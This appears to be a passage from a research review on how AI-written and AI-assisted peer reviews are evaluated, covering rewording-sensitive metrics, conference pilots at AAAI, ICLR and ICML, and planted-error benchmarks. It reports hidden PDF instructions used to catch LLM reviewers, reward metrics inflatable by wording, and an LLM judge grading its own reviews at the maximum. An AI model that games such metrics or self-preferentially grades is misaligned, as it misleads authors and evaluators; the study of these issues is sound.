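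The rewrites were much harder to read by the Flesch reading ease score, which fell from 38 to 17, so it would be slightly misleading to call them polished. The score is based only on the length of words and sentences, and a higher score means easier reading. First-person pronouns fell from 5.0 per review to 1.9, while references to the paper's sections, figures and tables hardly changed, at 1.6 per review before and 1.7 after.

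The dataset was originally meant for testing detectors of AI-written text, where the distinction between form and content also matters. The two most accurate detectors, Anchor and Fast-DetectGPT, each classified about 90% of reviews correctly when every review was either fully human or fully AI-generated. Either label is defensible for the rewrites, because they express a person's opinions in a model's wording. Anchor labelled 99% of them as human and Fast-DetectGPT only 37%. Anchor compares a review with AI reviews of the same paper, so it probably responds more to the ideas, while Fast-DetectGPT measures how predictable the wording is.

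Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging a Review by its Cover*, used the rewrites to test 29 metrics for grading reviews. The metrics come from four published systems, ReviewEval, REMOR, RottenReviews and ScholarPeer, and all are meant to measure content. The researchers left out three others that explicitly measure style or presentation. GPT-5-mini did the grading with each system's original instructions.

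For each pair, they subtracted the original review's score from the rewrite's, and then applied two tests to the differences.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks for a systematic shift. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If rewriting has no effect, the two sums should be about equal. For differences of +0.5, +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, the positive sum is 14 and the negative sum is 1. With five pairs this could easily be luck, but the same imbalance over hundreds of pairs could not.

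A metric can pass that test simply because there is too little data to detect a shift. The second test, for equivalence, therefore assumes the opposite, that the average shift is at least 0.2 standard deviations of the differences in one direction or the other. A metric counts as robust only if the data rule out a shift that large in either direction. The 0.2 bound follows a convention for a small effect. With 29 metrics, some would pass or fail by chance, so the researchers also lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/29, or about 0.0017.

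Rewriting raised Comprehensiveness, one of the RottenReviews metrics, for example, by 0.383 on average on a scale from 0 to 5. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.305, so the bound was 0.2 × 0.305 = 0.061, and the shift was more than six times as large. If the differences follow a bell curve, about nine in ten were positive. Yet the rewriting models had never seen the paper, so they had no further information about it to add.

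In all, 23 of the 29 metrics were sensitive to rewriting, and only six were robust. A few examples:

| Metric | Scale | Average shift | SD of differences | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.383 | 0.305 | 0.061 | Sensitive |
| Relevance Alignment (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.012 | 0.060 | 0.012 | Sensitive |
| Overall Depth (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.058 | 0.149 | 0.030 | Sensitive |
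| Analytical Depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.192 | 0.782 | 0.156 | Sensitive |
| Total Insights (ReviewEval) | count | −0.356 | 4.577 | 0.915 | Robust |
| Actionability Score (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.001 | 0.058 | 0.012 | Robust |

RottenReviews also has an overall score out of 100, which rose by 5.6 points. If AI reviews beat human ones by five points on this score, the difference might come only from wording.

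Some marks rose, but all five ScholarPeer metrics fell, by between 0.27 and 1.19 points on a scale from 1 to 10. ScholarPeer grades a review by comparing it with a human-written one, and Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that it penalised the rewrites for sounding less like the human reference. The common fault is therefore sensitivity to form, which does not always favour polish. Comparison with a human review may also have exposed details that the rewrite had lost, although small losses would hardly explain a fall of more than a point in analytical depth.

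### Why some metrics held

The six robust metrics are ReviewEval's count of insights, count of actionable insights and actionability score, and REMOR's metrics for criticism, methods and results. Amirshahi and colleagues point out that these metrics concern fairly concrete things. A request to rerun an experiment with a fairer baseline remains after rewording, so a judge counting requests should find it again. But a judge asked about overall depth has to form an impression, which style affects.

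This is plausible but incomplete. REMOR's metrics for examples and for suggestions sound just as concrete, and both failed, although they rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results also depend on the judge. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 24 of the 29 metrics kept their classification, but the five that changed include all three REMOR metrics that were robust with GPT-5-mini. The researchers describe the disagreements as close to the statistical boundary. That is hard to reconcile with ScholarPeer's metric for constructive value, another of the five, which fell by four times its bound when GPT-5-mini was the judge.

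"Robust" also means less than it sounds, because the bound grows with the noise. The difference in the number of insights between an original and its rewrite had a standard deviation of 4.6, so the bound was 0.9, and the metric could lose a third of an insight on average and still pass. That is fine for comparing two large groups of reviews, where the noise averages out, but the metric would be a poor way to pick the best individual review. The actionability score is more convincingly robust, since its average barely shifted and the change varied little from pair to pair.

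Conversely, a very consistent metric can fail because of a negligible shift. Relevance Alignment failed after rising by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 5. In an earlier version of *Judging a Review by its Cover*, it passed with the same average shift because the standard deviation was 0.129 instead of 0.060, which made the bound about twice as wide. The later version averages RottenReviews scores over each paper's reviews, which reduces the spread. This change in grouping lowered the count of robust metrics from seven to six, so the exact count deserves less attention than the large shifts.

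The data are also nested, since six rewrites share one original and several reviews share one paper. For ReviewEval and REMOR, the analysis used one review per paper in each condition. In the worst case, where six rewrites provide no more information than one, there are only 160 independent comparisons. The standard error of the average shift is then 1/√160, or 0.079 standard deviations. Even a metric with an average shift of zero would be just 2.5 standard errors inside the bound, which gives a p-value of about 0.006 and misses the threshold of 0.0017, so no metric with a bound of this kind could pass. Comprehensiveness, with a shift of 1.26 standard deviations, would still fail by a wide margin. The real dependence is presumably milder, but the evidence that some metrics are robust is clearly weaker than the evidence that others are not.

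These results assume that the rewrites preserved the meaning. Three computer science graduate students checked 50 of the 4,044 pairs, with two students per pair, and in 94% of their judgments both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback. That is encouraging, but the sample is about 1% of the data, and a graduate student may miss a subtle change in a specialist's objection. Lost content could explain some of the falls in score, but it is a much weaker explanation for the rises.

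A metric's flaws matter more when it is used to train a model. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), REMOR's developers combined measures of criticism, relevance and suggestions into a reward for training an AI reviewer. If rewording alone raises part of the reward, the AI reviewer is likely to learn that wording.

### High marks for uninformative reviewers

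*Judging a Review by its Cover* changed the wording of reviews but kept their opinions. A complementary approach is to grade the same reviews by several methods and see whether the methods agree. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, criticizes most evaluations for relying on word overlap or on one LLM-judge score for the whole review. Fichtl and colleagues show how much such a score can leave out.

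In one study, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Scout reviewed 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers that later appeared in *Nature Communications*. The researchers looked for the versions the human reviewers had seen, since revisions may already have fixed the faults. GPT-5 then read each manuscript with one review and graded the review from 1 to 7. On the ICLR papers, the human and Llama reviews both averaged 3.5, Qwen's averaged 5.8 and GPT-5's own averaged 6.7.

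The reviews' own scores for the papers tell a different story:

| Reviewer | Judge's grade for the review (1–7) | Average score for the paper | Correlation with human scores | Accepted minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 7.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama | 3.5 | 7.9 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Human | 3.5 | 4.3 | n/a | 1.53 |

Qwen gave nearly every paper about 7.9, whether or not the conference accepted it, but the judge rated its reviews far above the human ones. Both results can hold because the judge was grading the comments, and a review can contain useful comments and still end in a useless score. But a conference that relied only on the judge's grade would not find out that Qwen's scores barely distinguished the papers.

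GPT-5 gave its own reviews the maximum of 5 for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness on all 50 papers. Fichtl and colleagues raise self-preference as a possible reason, but it does not explain the high grades for Qwen. Length may have helped. GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words against 454 for the human ones, yet they still got 4.0 out of 5 for conciseness, compared with 4.4 for the human reviews. Length alone does not explain the grades, though, because Llama's reviews were four times as long as the human ones and did no better overall. The judge marked them down for weak evidence.

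GPT-5's reviews did have substance. Fichtl and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to split all the reviews into separate concerns and match them across reviews. At ICLR, GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had listed, while a human reviewer raised 27% of those listed by the other human reviewers. Across both venues, GPT-5 covered essential concerns more often than minor ones, at 46% and 12% respectively.

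Much of that lead came from volume. The median GPT-5 review contained 36 concerns, compared with 11 for the median human review. When the researchers cut each review to the number of weaknesses a typical human reviewer listed, GPT-5 did about as well as the humans. But they averaged over every possible selection of that size, so a reviewer's best points were as likely to be kept as its weakest. GPT-5 might do better if asked for only its most important concerns. An author who receives all 36 has to pick out the important ones and also check those that no human raised.

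The same data show that a measure of actionability can stay stable when a review is reworded and still be very easy to inflate. GPT-5 attached a recommended action to 100% of the weaknesses it listed, Llama to 98% and Qwen to 97%, while human reviewers did so for 69%. The models' recommendations were more often for extra experiments or analyses, and the humans' for clarifications. A model can raise its score just by ending each complaint with a request for another experiment.

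### Counting references and equations

One can count signs of specificity in a review's text instead of asking a judge whether the review is specific. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, did this for 11,000 reviews that five models wrote about 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. They counted references to figures, sections, equations and the like, looked up formal citations in bibliographic databases, and used a small LLM to classify whether each review engaged with the mathematics.

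Human reviews averaged 2.3 references to parts of the paper, compared with 0.8 for DeepSeek-V3, 2.5 for GPT-5 and 5.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. Although GPT-5's count was close to the human one, its reviews were 2.7 times as long, so its references were much sparser. GPT-5 engaged with mathematics in 76% of its reviews, compared with 43% for humans. None of the general-purpose models gave citations in a standard format. OpenReviewer, a model trained specifically on expert reviews, gave some, and the databases confirmed about a third of them, which is close to the human rate.

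Anyone can check these counts, and the *PeerPrism* figures suggest that references largely survive rewording. But the counts depend heavily on the instructions. A more detailed prompt increased the number of references by a factor of 1.2 to 5.5, depending on the model. When Sadeghian and colleagues gave LLMs human reviews to expand, along with the papers, references rose from 1.6 to 6.0 per review. Some of these references may point to useful evidence, but others may be no more than a phrase like "as shown in Figure 2".

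Żurawicki and colleagues compared the reference counts with predictions from a model trained on human ratings of how useful reviews are to authors. The correlation was 0.39 for AI reviews and 0.30 for human ones, so reference counts account for roughly 15% and 9% of the variation in predicted usefulness. They are therefore a weak proxy for usefulness, even if the model's predictions are accurate.

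*PRAIB* also measured how many human-noted weaknesses each AI review covered. Average coverage was 79%, and GPT-5 reached 93%, although the abstract says that LLMs "frequently overlook" these weaknesses. Fichtl and colleagues got 52% for the same version of GPT-5 at ICLR. The two studies used different papers, different prompts and different models to decide what counted as a match (Gemma 3 12B in *PRAIB*, GPT-5.5 in the other study). A lenient matcher might accept any two complaints about missing baselines, while a strict one would require both to name the same baseline. *PRAIB* gives no coverage figure for a second human reviewer under the same matching rules, so GPT-5's 93% could be far above human performance or no better.

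## AI reviews and AI coaching at large conferences

Most of the AI reviews discussed so far came from researchers' own studies, and no author had to answer them. Three large conferences have tried LLMs in live reviewing and measured the results. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, ICLR gave human reviewers automated advice on their reviews, and ICML varied what reviewers were allowed to do with LLMs.

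### How AAAI-26 produced its reviews

AAAI is a major conference covering all of AI. It received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. In the autumn of 2025, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results. The AI reviews replaced no human reviewer. They contained no scores or recommendations, so the usual inflated AI scores did not enter the process. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

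OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews. It received each paper both as a PDF and as converted text, because in early tests it had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. It then assessed the paper in five stages:

- The story stage asked whether the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the evidence fit together.
- The presentation stage covered clarity and organisation.
- The evaluations stage covered baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics, and the model could run Python code.
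- The correctness stage covered equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python.
- The significance stage compared the paper with related work, which the model could look up on the web.

Each stage used the results of the earlier ones. GPT-5 then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revised it.

The correctness stage is the clearest check on substance. A model that recalculates the difference between two averages can find a factual defect, such as the 4.1 that should have been 3.5 in the homework paper, however well the paper is written. The evaluations stage also covers judgment defects such as an unfair comparison, but running code helps less there, since no calculation would reveal that the extra weekly lesson matters. The significance stage looks beyond the paper, but the model was instructed to disregard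 preprints, so it could easily miss recent competing work that no venue had published yet. GPT-5 also reread the draft to check the substance of the review, but it was checking its own work.

Other steps dealt with the form of the reviews. The instructions required a title, a synopsis, a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references in a standard format. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then screened the finished reviews for missing parts, offensive language, bias and anything that revealed the authors' identities. People inspected the reviews it flagged and found several papers that had broken the anonymity rules. The screening model also rated each review's overall quality and apparent effort. But it never received the paper, so it could not tell a correct criticism from a confidently stated mistake, and its rating could reflect little more than surface quality.

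Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations from 100 reviews with an automated tool, then inspected the doubtful cases by hand. They found one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. This shows that the cited works exist, but not that they support the reviewer's point.

### What authors and committee members thought

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they had access to, human or AI. They submitted 5,834 responses, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of the nine criteria. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (+0.67), raising points they had not considered (+0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (+0.54) and the research design (+0.49), and being thorough (+0.48). But they thought AI reviews were more likely to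 overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

The AI reviews were better at finding errors but also made more errors themselves, probably because they contained more technical remarks. A reviewer who makes thirty such remarks will usually have more correct remarks and more mistaken ones than a reviewer who makes five.

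These ratings may not be representative, because answering was voluntary and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. Authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, which can cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

Respondents also knew which reviews came from an AI system. This could have raised or lowered their ratings, but 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful and only 16.8% said they had not.

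Only the human reviews came with scores. Goldberg and colleagues had found that authors grade a review much higher when it favours their paper, so an author with a low score had a reason to resent the human reviews but not the AI one. The scores are probably not the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Finally, the overall averages combine authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review, AI or human, half a point lower than committee members did, that alone would make the AI reviews appear almost 0.2 points better. This effect is too small to explain an advantage of 0.67, but it is as large as some of the smaller differences. Comparing the ratings within each group avoids the problem. In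 these comparisons, the differences between AI and human reviews were consistently larger among authors than among committee members.

When asked about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would likely have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Just 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The pilot cannot show whether the reviews changed any decisions, because every paper got one, leaving no comparison group.

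In 320 written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was weak judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of particular fields. They most often praised the actionable advice and the thoroughness. Thoroughness and excessive length are partly the same trait, since a review that covers everything takes longer to read and makes the important points harder to find.

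Biswas and colleagues say tighter length limits would easily fix the verbosity. I doubt it is that simple, because a shorter review is only better if the model drops the less important points, and respondents had complained about how it prioritized them.

### Planted errors in AAAI papers

To measure which errors the system could find, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five stages. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had another model, GPT-5.4, plant 783 errors in the source files, one at a time. An edit might remove a baseline or misinterpret the data. The researchers then compared the full system's reviews with reviews generated from a single prompt. An LLM judge decided whether each review explicitly identified the planted error, and two people who checked 40 of these verdicts agreed with all but one.

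The last column below comes from a separate check of 35 planted errors. Two people independently judged whether each was a real scientific error that a reviewer should point out.

| Type of planted error | Number | Found by single prompt | Found by matching stage | Found by full system | Valid according to both checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
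| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The full system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the single prompt, and it did better on every type of error. So the extra stages did more than make the reviews look thorough. The gain was smallest for presentation and correctness, at 15 percentage points each, and largest for story, at 32 points.

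The significance results are less encouraging, because the significance stage found 82 of the 154 errors but the finished reviews mentioned only 69. The model dropped some findings when it combined the stages into one review, perhaps because claims about novelty are harder to support from the paper itself. The number of presentation errors caught rose from 90 in the presentation stage to 98 in the finished reviews. This fits the complaint that the reviews nitpicked and judged the big picture poorly.

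The checkers' verdicts make the detection rates harder to interpret. Both checkers accepted only 22 of the 35 sampled errors, or 63%. They agreed that nine others were too minor to mention and disagreed about the remaining four. If that share holds for the whole benchmark, a reviewer who reported every error both checkers would accept, and no others, would score about 63%, about the same as the full system. A reviewer who also reported minor errors could score higher. The correctness errors are the most convincing part of the benchmark, because the checkers accepted six of the seven they saw.

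The benchmark also measures only recall, the share of planted errors that a review mentions. It doesn't penalize false alarms, so a review with fifty complaints loses no points if forty are wrong. A longer review has more chances to mention the planted error, and the comparison did not hold length fixed. There was no human baseline, so 64% could be better or worse than a typical AAAI reviewer's recall.

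Many survey respondents liked the AI reviews and thought the reviews had found real errors. Authors know their own papers well, so their opinion is worth something, but nobody checked whether the errors they had in mind were real. The benchmark, which doesn't depend on readers' opinions, shows that the system finds many known errors and that the stages help. Neither measures what share of the criticisms in the real AAAI reviews were correct and important. To estimate that, experts would have to check a random sample of the criticisms, ideally mixed with human ones and without knowing which were which.

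### Coaching reviewers at ICLR 2025

A year before the AAAI pilot, ICLR tried a more modest use of LLMs. Its Review Feedback Agent commented on human reviews, but reviewers still judged the papers themselves. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested it in a randomised trial on 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers.

The agent used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024. Two copies independently looked for problems in a review, a third merged their lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments and a fifth formatted the result. The agent looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not allowed to suggest new criticisms. Before posting the feedback, the researchers ran automated tests that mostly concerned its form. They checked that it was constructive, addressed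 the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format.

The papers were randomly split into three equal groups. No reviews were eligible for feedback in the first group, half were in the second, and all were in the third. The agent replied about an hour after a review was posted, and only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the reply. Reviewers were free to ignore it. Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The agent rated most of the others as already good enough.

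Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's effect, because the 26.6% excludes selected reviews that needed no feedback, while the control group includes such reviews. Counting all the selected reviews, at least 22.4% received feedback and were later revised, so the difference is at least 13 percentage points. The agent prompted many revisions, but most reviewers who received feedback did not revise their reviews.

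Reviews in the selected group grew by 21 words on average, compared with 7 in the control group. Reviews that reviewers revised after feedback grew by 80 words. The 14-word difference between the groups is the safer estimate of the agent's effect, because reviewers who chose to revise were probably already more diligent.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Each review had received three or four pieces of feedback, and the reviewer had used more than 60% of it. The result therefore applies to reviewers who took the advice, and is weak evidence of the average effect of offering it. The revised reviews were probably longer too, and the padding experiment at NeurIPS 2022 showed that people give longer reviews higher marks even when the extra words are useless. Length alone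 seems unlikely to explain such a strong preference, but the raters could have been responding to comments that only seemed more specific.

The published examples show both kinds of revision. One reviewer had complained briefly that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the agent asked why this was a problem, the reviewer improved the substance of the comment by citing two earlier papers that went beyond the assumption and explaining how the authors could extend their analysis. Another reviewer had complained that the paper covered few visual tasks beyond classification. The agent suggested two questions for the authors about object detection and segmentation, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word, which made the comment more actionable but added none of the reviewer's own thinking.

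In a third example, the reviewer asked about performance on Llama, a family of language models, and the agent pointed out that the paper already reported results for one version. The reviewer then asked about a newer version instead. The feedback corrected a factual error in the review, but the authors still faced a request for another experiment. Such corrections were rare because the agent had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it, so the vast majority of its feedback concerned vagueness.

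Authors' replies to reviews in the selected group were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, which is plausible, but longer reviews also give authors more to answer, and word counts don't measure the quality of a discussion.

The effect on the acceptance rate was small at most. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so a modest increase remains possible. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the aim as improving discussion between authors and reviewers, not arguing for or against papers, so a change in the acceptance rate would not have been a sign of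 success. Better reviews could also improve decisions without changing the acceptance rate, if they led to some good papers being accepted and some weak ones rejected.

### Allowing LLMs at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 tested rules for using LLMs rather than a particular tool. Its conservative policy banned reviewers from using LLMs. Its permissive policy let them use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the main track in two ways.

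First, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and switched a random 10% to the conservative one. All reviewers of the switched papers had to work without LLMs, while the other papers could have reviewers under either policy. Second, they randomly assigned some willing reviewers to one policy or the other and compared reviews of the same paper. This gave 940 papers with at least one review under each policy.

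The outcomes for whole papers were almost identical:

| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean paper score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' mean rating of reviews (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and in the area chairs' ratings were clear, and both were small. Reviews under the permissive policy were 250 characters (about 40 words) longer, and the area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, this advantage fell to 0.04, so about half of it may come from length. The adjustment can't show whether the extra words were useful, and if they were, the area chairs were right to reward them.

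Comparing reviews of the same paper gave similar results for length, scores and confidence, but the area chairs' ratings did not differ. This doesn't really contradict the advantage of 0.08, which falls within the comparison's confidence interval of −0.11 to 0.10. Overall, area chairs saw little or no improvement.

These results are about policies, which many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the PDFs that would make an LLM include certain phrases in its output. This exposed 398 reviewers who had broken the ban and who also had submissions at the conference, and it led to the rejection of 497 papers.

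Kim and colleagues also ran 500 reviews from each randomised group through Pangram's detector. It classified 48.2% of reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, and 35.4% of those under the permissive policy. The researchers reasonably conclude that the policy changed behaviour, so the null results don't simply mean that everybody ignored it. But the difference was only 13 percentage points. If the policy changed AI involvement in only 13 of every 100 reviews, its effect on those reviews could be almost eight times the average effect across all reviews. The confidence interval for the difference in scores, about 0.07 points either way, would then allow an effect of about half a point on each affected review, which is large on a six-point scale.

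That calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because Pangram can't detect a reviewer who uses an LLM only to understand the paper. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some LLM use, a gap of 69 points between the policies. With that gap, the interval would include effects of only up to about a tenth of a point. The survey includes reviewers who had chosen their policy, so the true gap in the experiment was probably smaller. Either way, the experiment gives good evidence that permitting limited LLM use had little effect on scores at ICML, but much weaker evidence that using an LLM has no effect on a reviewer's score.

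Reviewers who used LLMs were more positive about the effects than the area chairs' ratings would suggest. Of these reviewers, 76.2% said their reviews had improved and 76.3% said they had saved time. People may overestimate how much LLMs help them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers' self-reported confidence and expertise did not correlate with the measured quality of their reviews. But even if quality stayed the same, saving time would benefit an overworked reviewer.

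The survey also asked whether ICML should try adding fully automated, clearly labelled reviews, like those at AAAI, alongside human ones. Just over half of respondents (53.9%) supported some form of trial, though more of them wanted it to be optional for authors than wanted it for every paper.

### Trials at NeurIPS and EMNLP

NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that could answer some of the questions ICML left open. For each paper, participating reviewers work without assistance, with an LLM and minimal guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition applied. The LLM is built into the reviewing site, and the organisers log all questions and answers, so they don't have to infer LLM use from a detector or a survey. But reviewers in the unassisted condition could still use an outside LLM. Area chairs may also rate longer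 reviews more highly, so the results will be easier to interpret if the analysis accounts for length. The organisers' description gives no results.

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a survey on the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews at EMNLP, a language technology conference. It also reports no results. Asking about accuracy separately is a good idea, since a review can be useful overall and still contain false criticisms. But the questionnaire is anonymous, and the reliability of the answers will depend on how carefully respondents check the reviews.

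A separate trial by ACL Rolling Review is closer to the coaching at ICLR. Its tool, REVAS, flags possible problems in human reviews. ACL Rolling Review warns in *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* that the tool may flag a review that has nothing wrong with it, and that a review without flags is not necessarily good.

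## Whether AI reviewers find errors that are known to be there

Planted errors, like those in the AAAI benchmark, give a firmer test than any rating of the review, because the researcher already knows what is wrong with the paper. A reviewer passes by identifying the error, regardless of the review's length or tone.

### Errors that undermine a paper's claims

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS*, a benchmark of 713 pairs, each a paper and one planted error. They started with 623 papers accepted in 2025 by the machine learning conference ICML, all posted online recently enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. An LLM listed each paper's main claims. For every claim, it edited the text to introduce a conceptual error that undermined the claim but would look plausible to a casual reader. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025 errors and GPT-5 produced 9,154.

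Each model first discarded the errors it considered too easy. A fresh copy of the same model, told that someone had broken a claim, then searched the altered paper, and the researchers dropped any error it found. In this search, GPT-5 found just over half of the errors that had not already been discarded. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's reached the benchmark. The benchmark is deliberately hard, so its detection rates are lower than they would be for errors in general.

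Five models received the PDF and listed up to ten passages that might contain an error, starting with the most serious. The researchers capped the length of each passage so that no model could succeed by quoting the whole paper. A passage counted as a hit if an LLM judge accepted it or if its wording was close to that of a passage affected by the error. To measure closeness, the researchers divided the number of word changes needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, and a result below 0.5 counted as close. This scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases.

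| Model | Found with top passage | Found with top 3 | Found with top 10 | Average passages listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 did best, at 39.1%, but much of its lead came from listing more passages. All five models listed between 19 and 25 passages for each planted error they found. GPT-5's score combines 44.0% on Gemini's errors with 30.9% on its own. The researchers had already removed the errors GPT-5 could find from its own set. GPT-5 still came first when they ranked the models without such same-model results.

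*FLAWS* counts a hit when a model points to a passage affected by the error. These passages include claims that the error undermines, such as the paper's main result, so a model can get credit for quoting a claim without noticing why it is no longer supported.

### A planted error and a review that misses it

One of the altered papers asks whether reviewers who collude by bidding on each other's papers can get those papers assigned to them without detection. Conferences often match reviewers to papers with a score that combines bids with T, the similarity between the reviewer's own work and the paper. T runs from 0 to 1. The original paper used

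S = ½T × 2ᵇ,

where b is 1 if the reviewer has bid on the paper and 0 otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed this to

S = ½T + 0.1b.

Under the original formula, a colluder with a T of 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, can raise their score from 0.26 to 0.52 by bidding. That beats everyone who has not bid, because nobody can score above 0.5 without a bid. Under the altered formula, the bid raises the score only to 0.36, so anyone with a T above 0.72 beats the colluder without bidding. The paper still reports that undetected colluders got up to 30% of the papers they were after, a result that the method it describes no longer supports.

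When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for errors in the altered paper, it listed four passages, and the formula was not among them. The following invented review puts three of its four suspicions into the usual form:

> **Summary:** The paper studies whether colluding reviewers can manipulate paper assignment through their bids without being detected. **Strengths:** The problem matters to every large conference, and the experiments cover two datasets and several detection algorithms. **Weaknesses:** One dataset lacks authorship information and text similarities, so the paper reconstructs both, and the results may not carry over to a real conference. One algorithm needs an undirected graph, and the conversion discards one-way bids. **Questions:** Would the results change if the colluders were not randomly selected authors? **Score:** 3.5 out of 5.

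The review has every expected part, and its complaints are specific and reasonable, so an LLM judge scoring it on coverage or constructiveness would take off few points.

Grok 4 did list the formula, as the sixth of its seven passages. This counted as a success because the wording matched, although the LLM judge had rejected it, and quoting a passage doesn't show that Grok identified what was wrong with it. The error is also very hard to spot, because a conference could sensibly use the altered formula. A reviewer would have to know the original or doubt that a bonus of 0.1 could have such a large effect. Two annotators accepted nearly all the sampled errors as valid, but a reviewer could be forgiven for missing one like this.

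### Contradictions of different severity

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that write whole reviews, using 257 papers from five AI conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro mapped how each paper's evidence, methods, theorems and experimental details supported its claims. GPT-4.1 then created 1,164 contradictions, each by rewriting a paragraph to contradict one point on a paper's map. The researchers graded the severity of each contradiction by the number of steps from that point to the nearest main claim. OpenAI's o3 judged whether a review had caught each contradiction.

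One paper shows that CLIP, a model that links images with text, can use its own vision encoder to defend against manipulated images. The contradiction at distance 0 is a statement that the encoder is insufficient for this. At distance 3, the edit changes experimental settings, including raising a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5.

| System | Model | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 3 | All contradictions |
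|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentReview | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.3% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| AI Reviewer | o4-mini | 11.2% | 7.7% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| LLM-Review | GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 7.9% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
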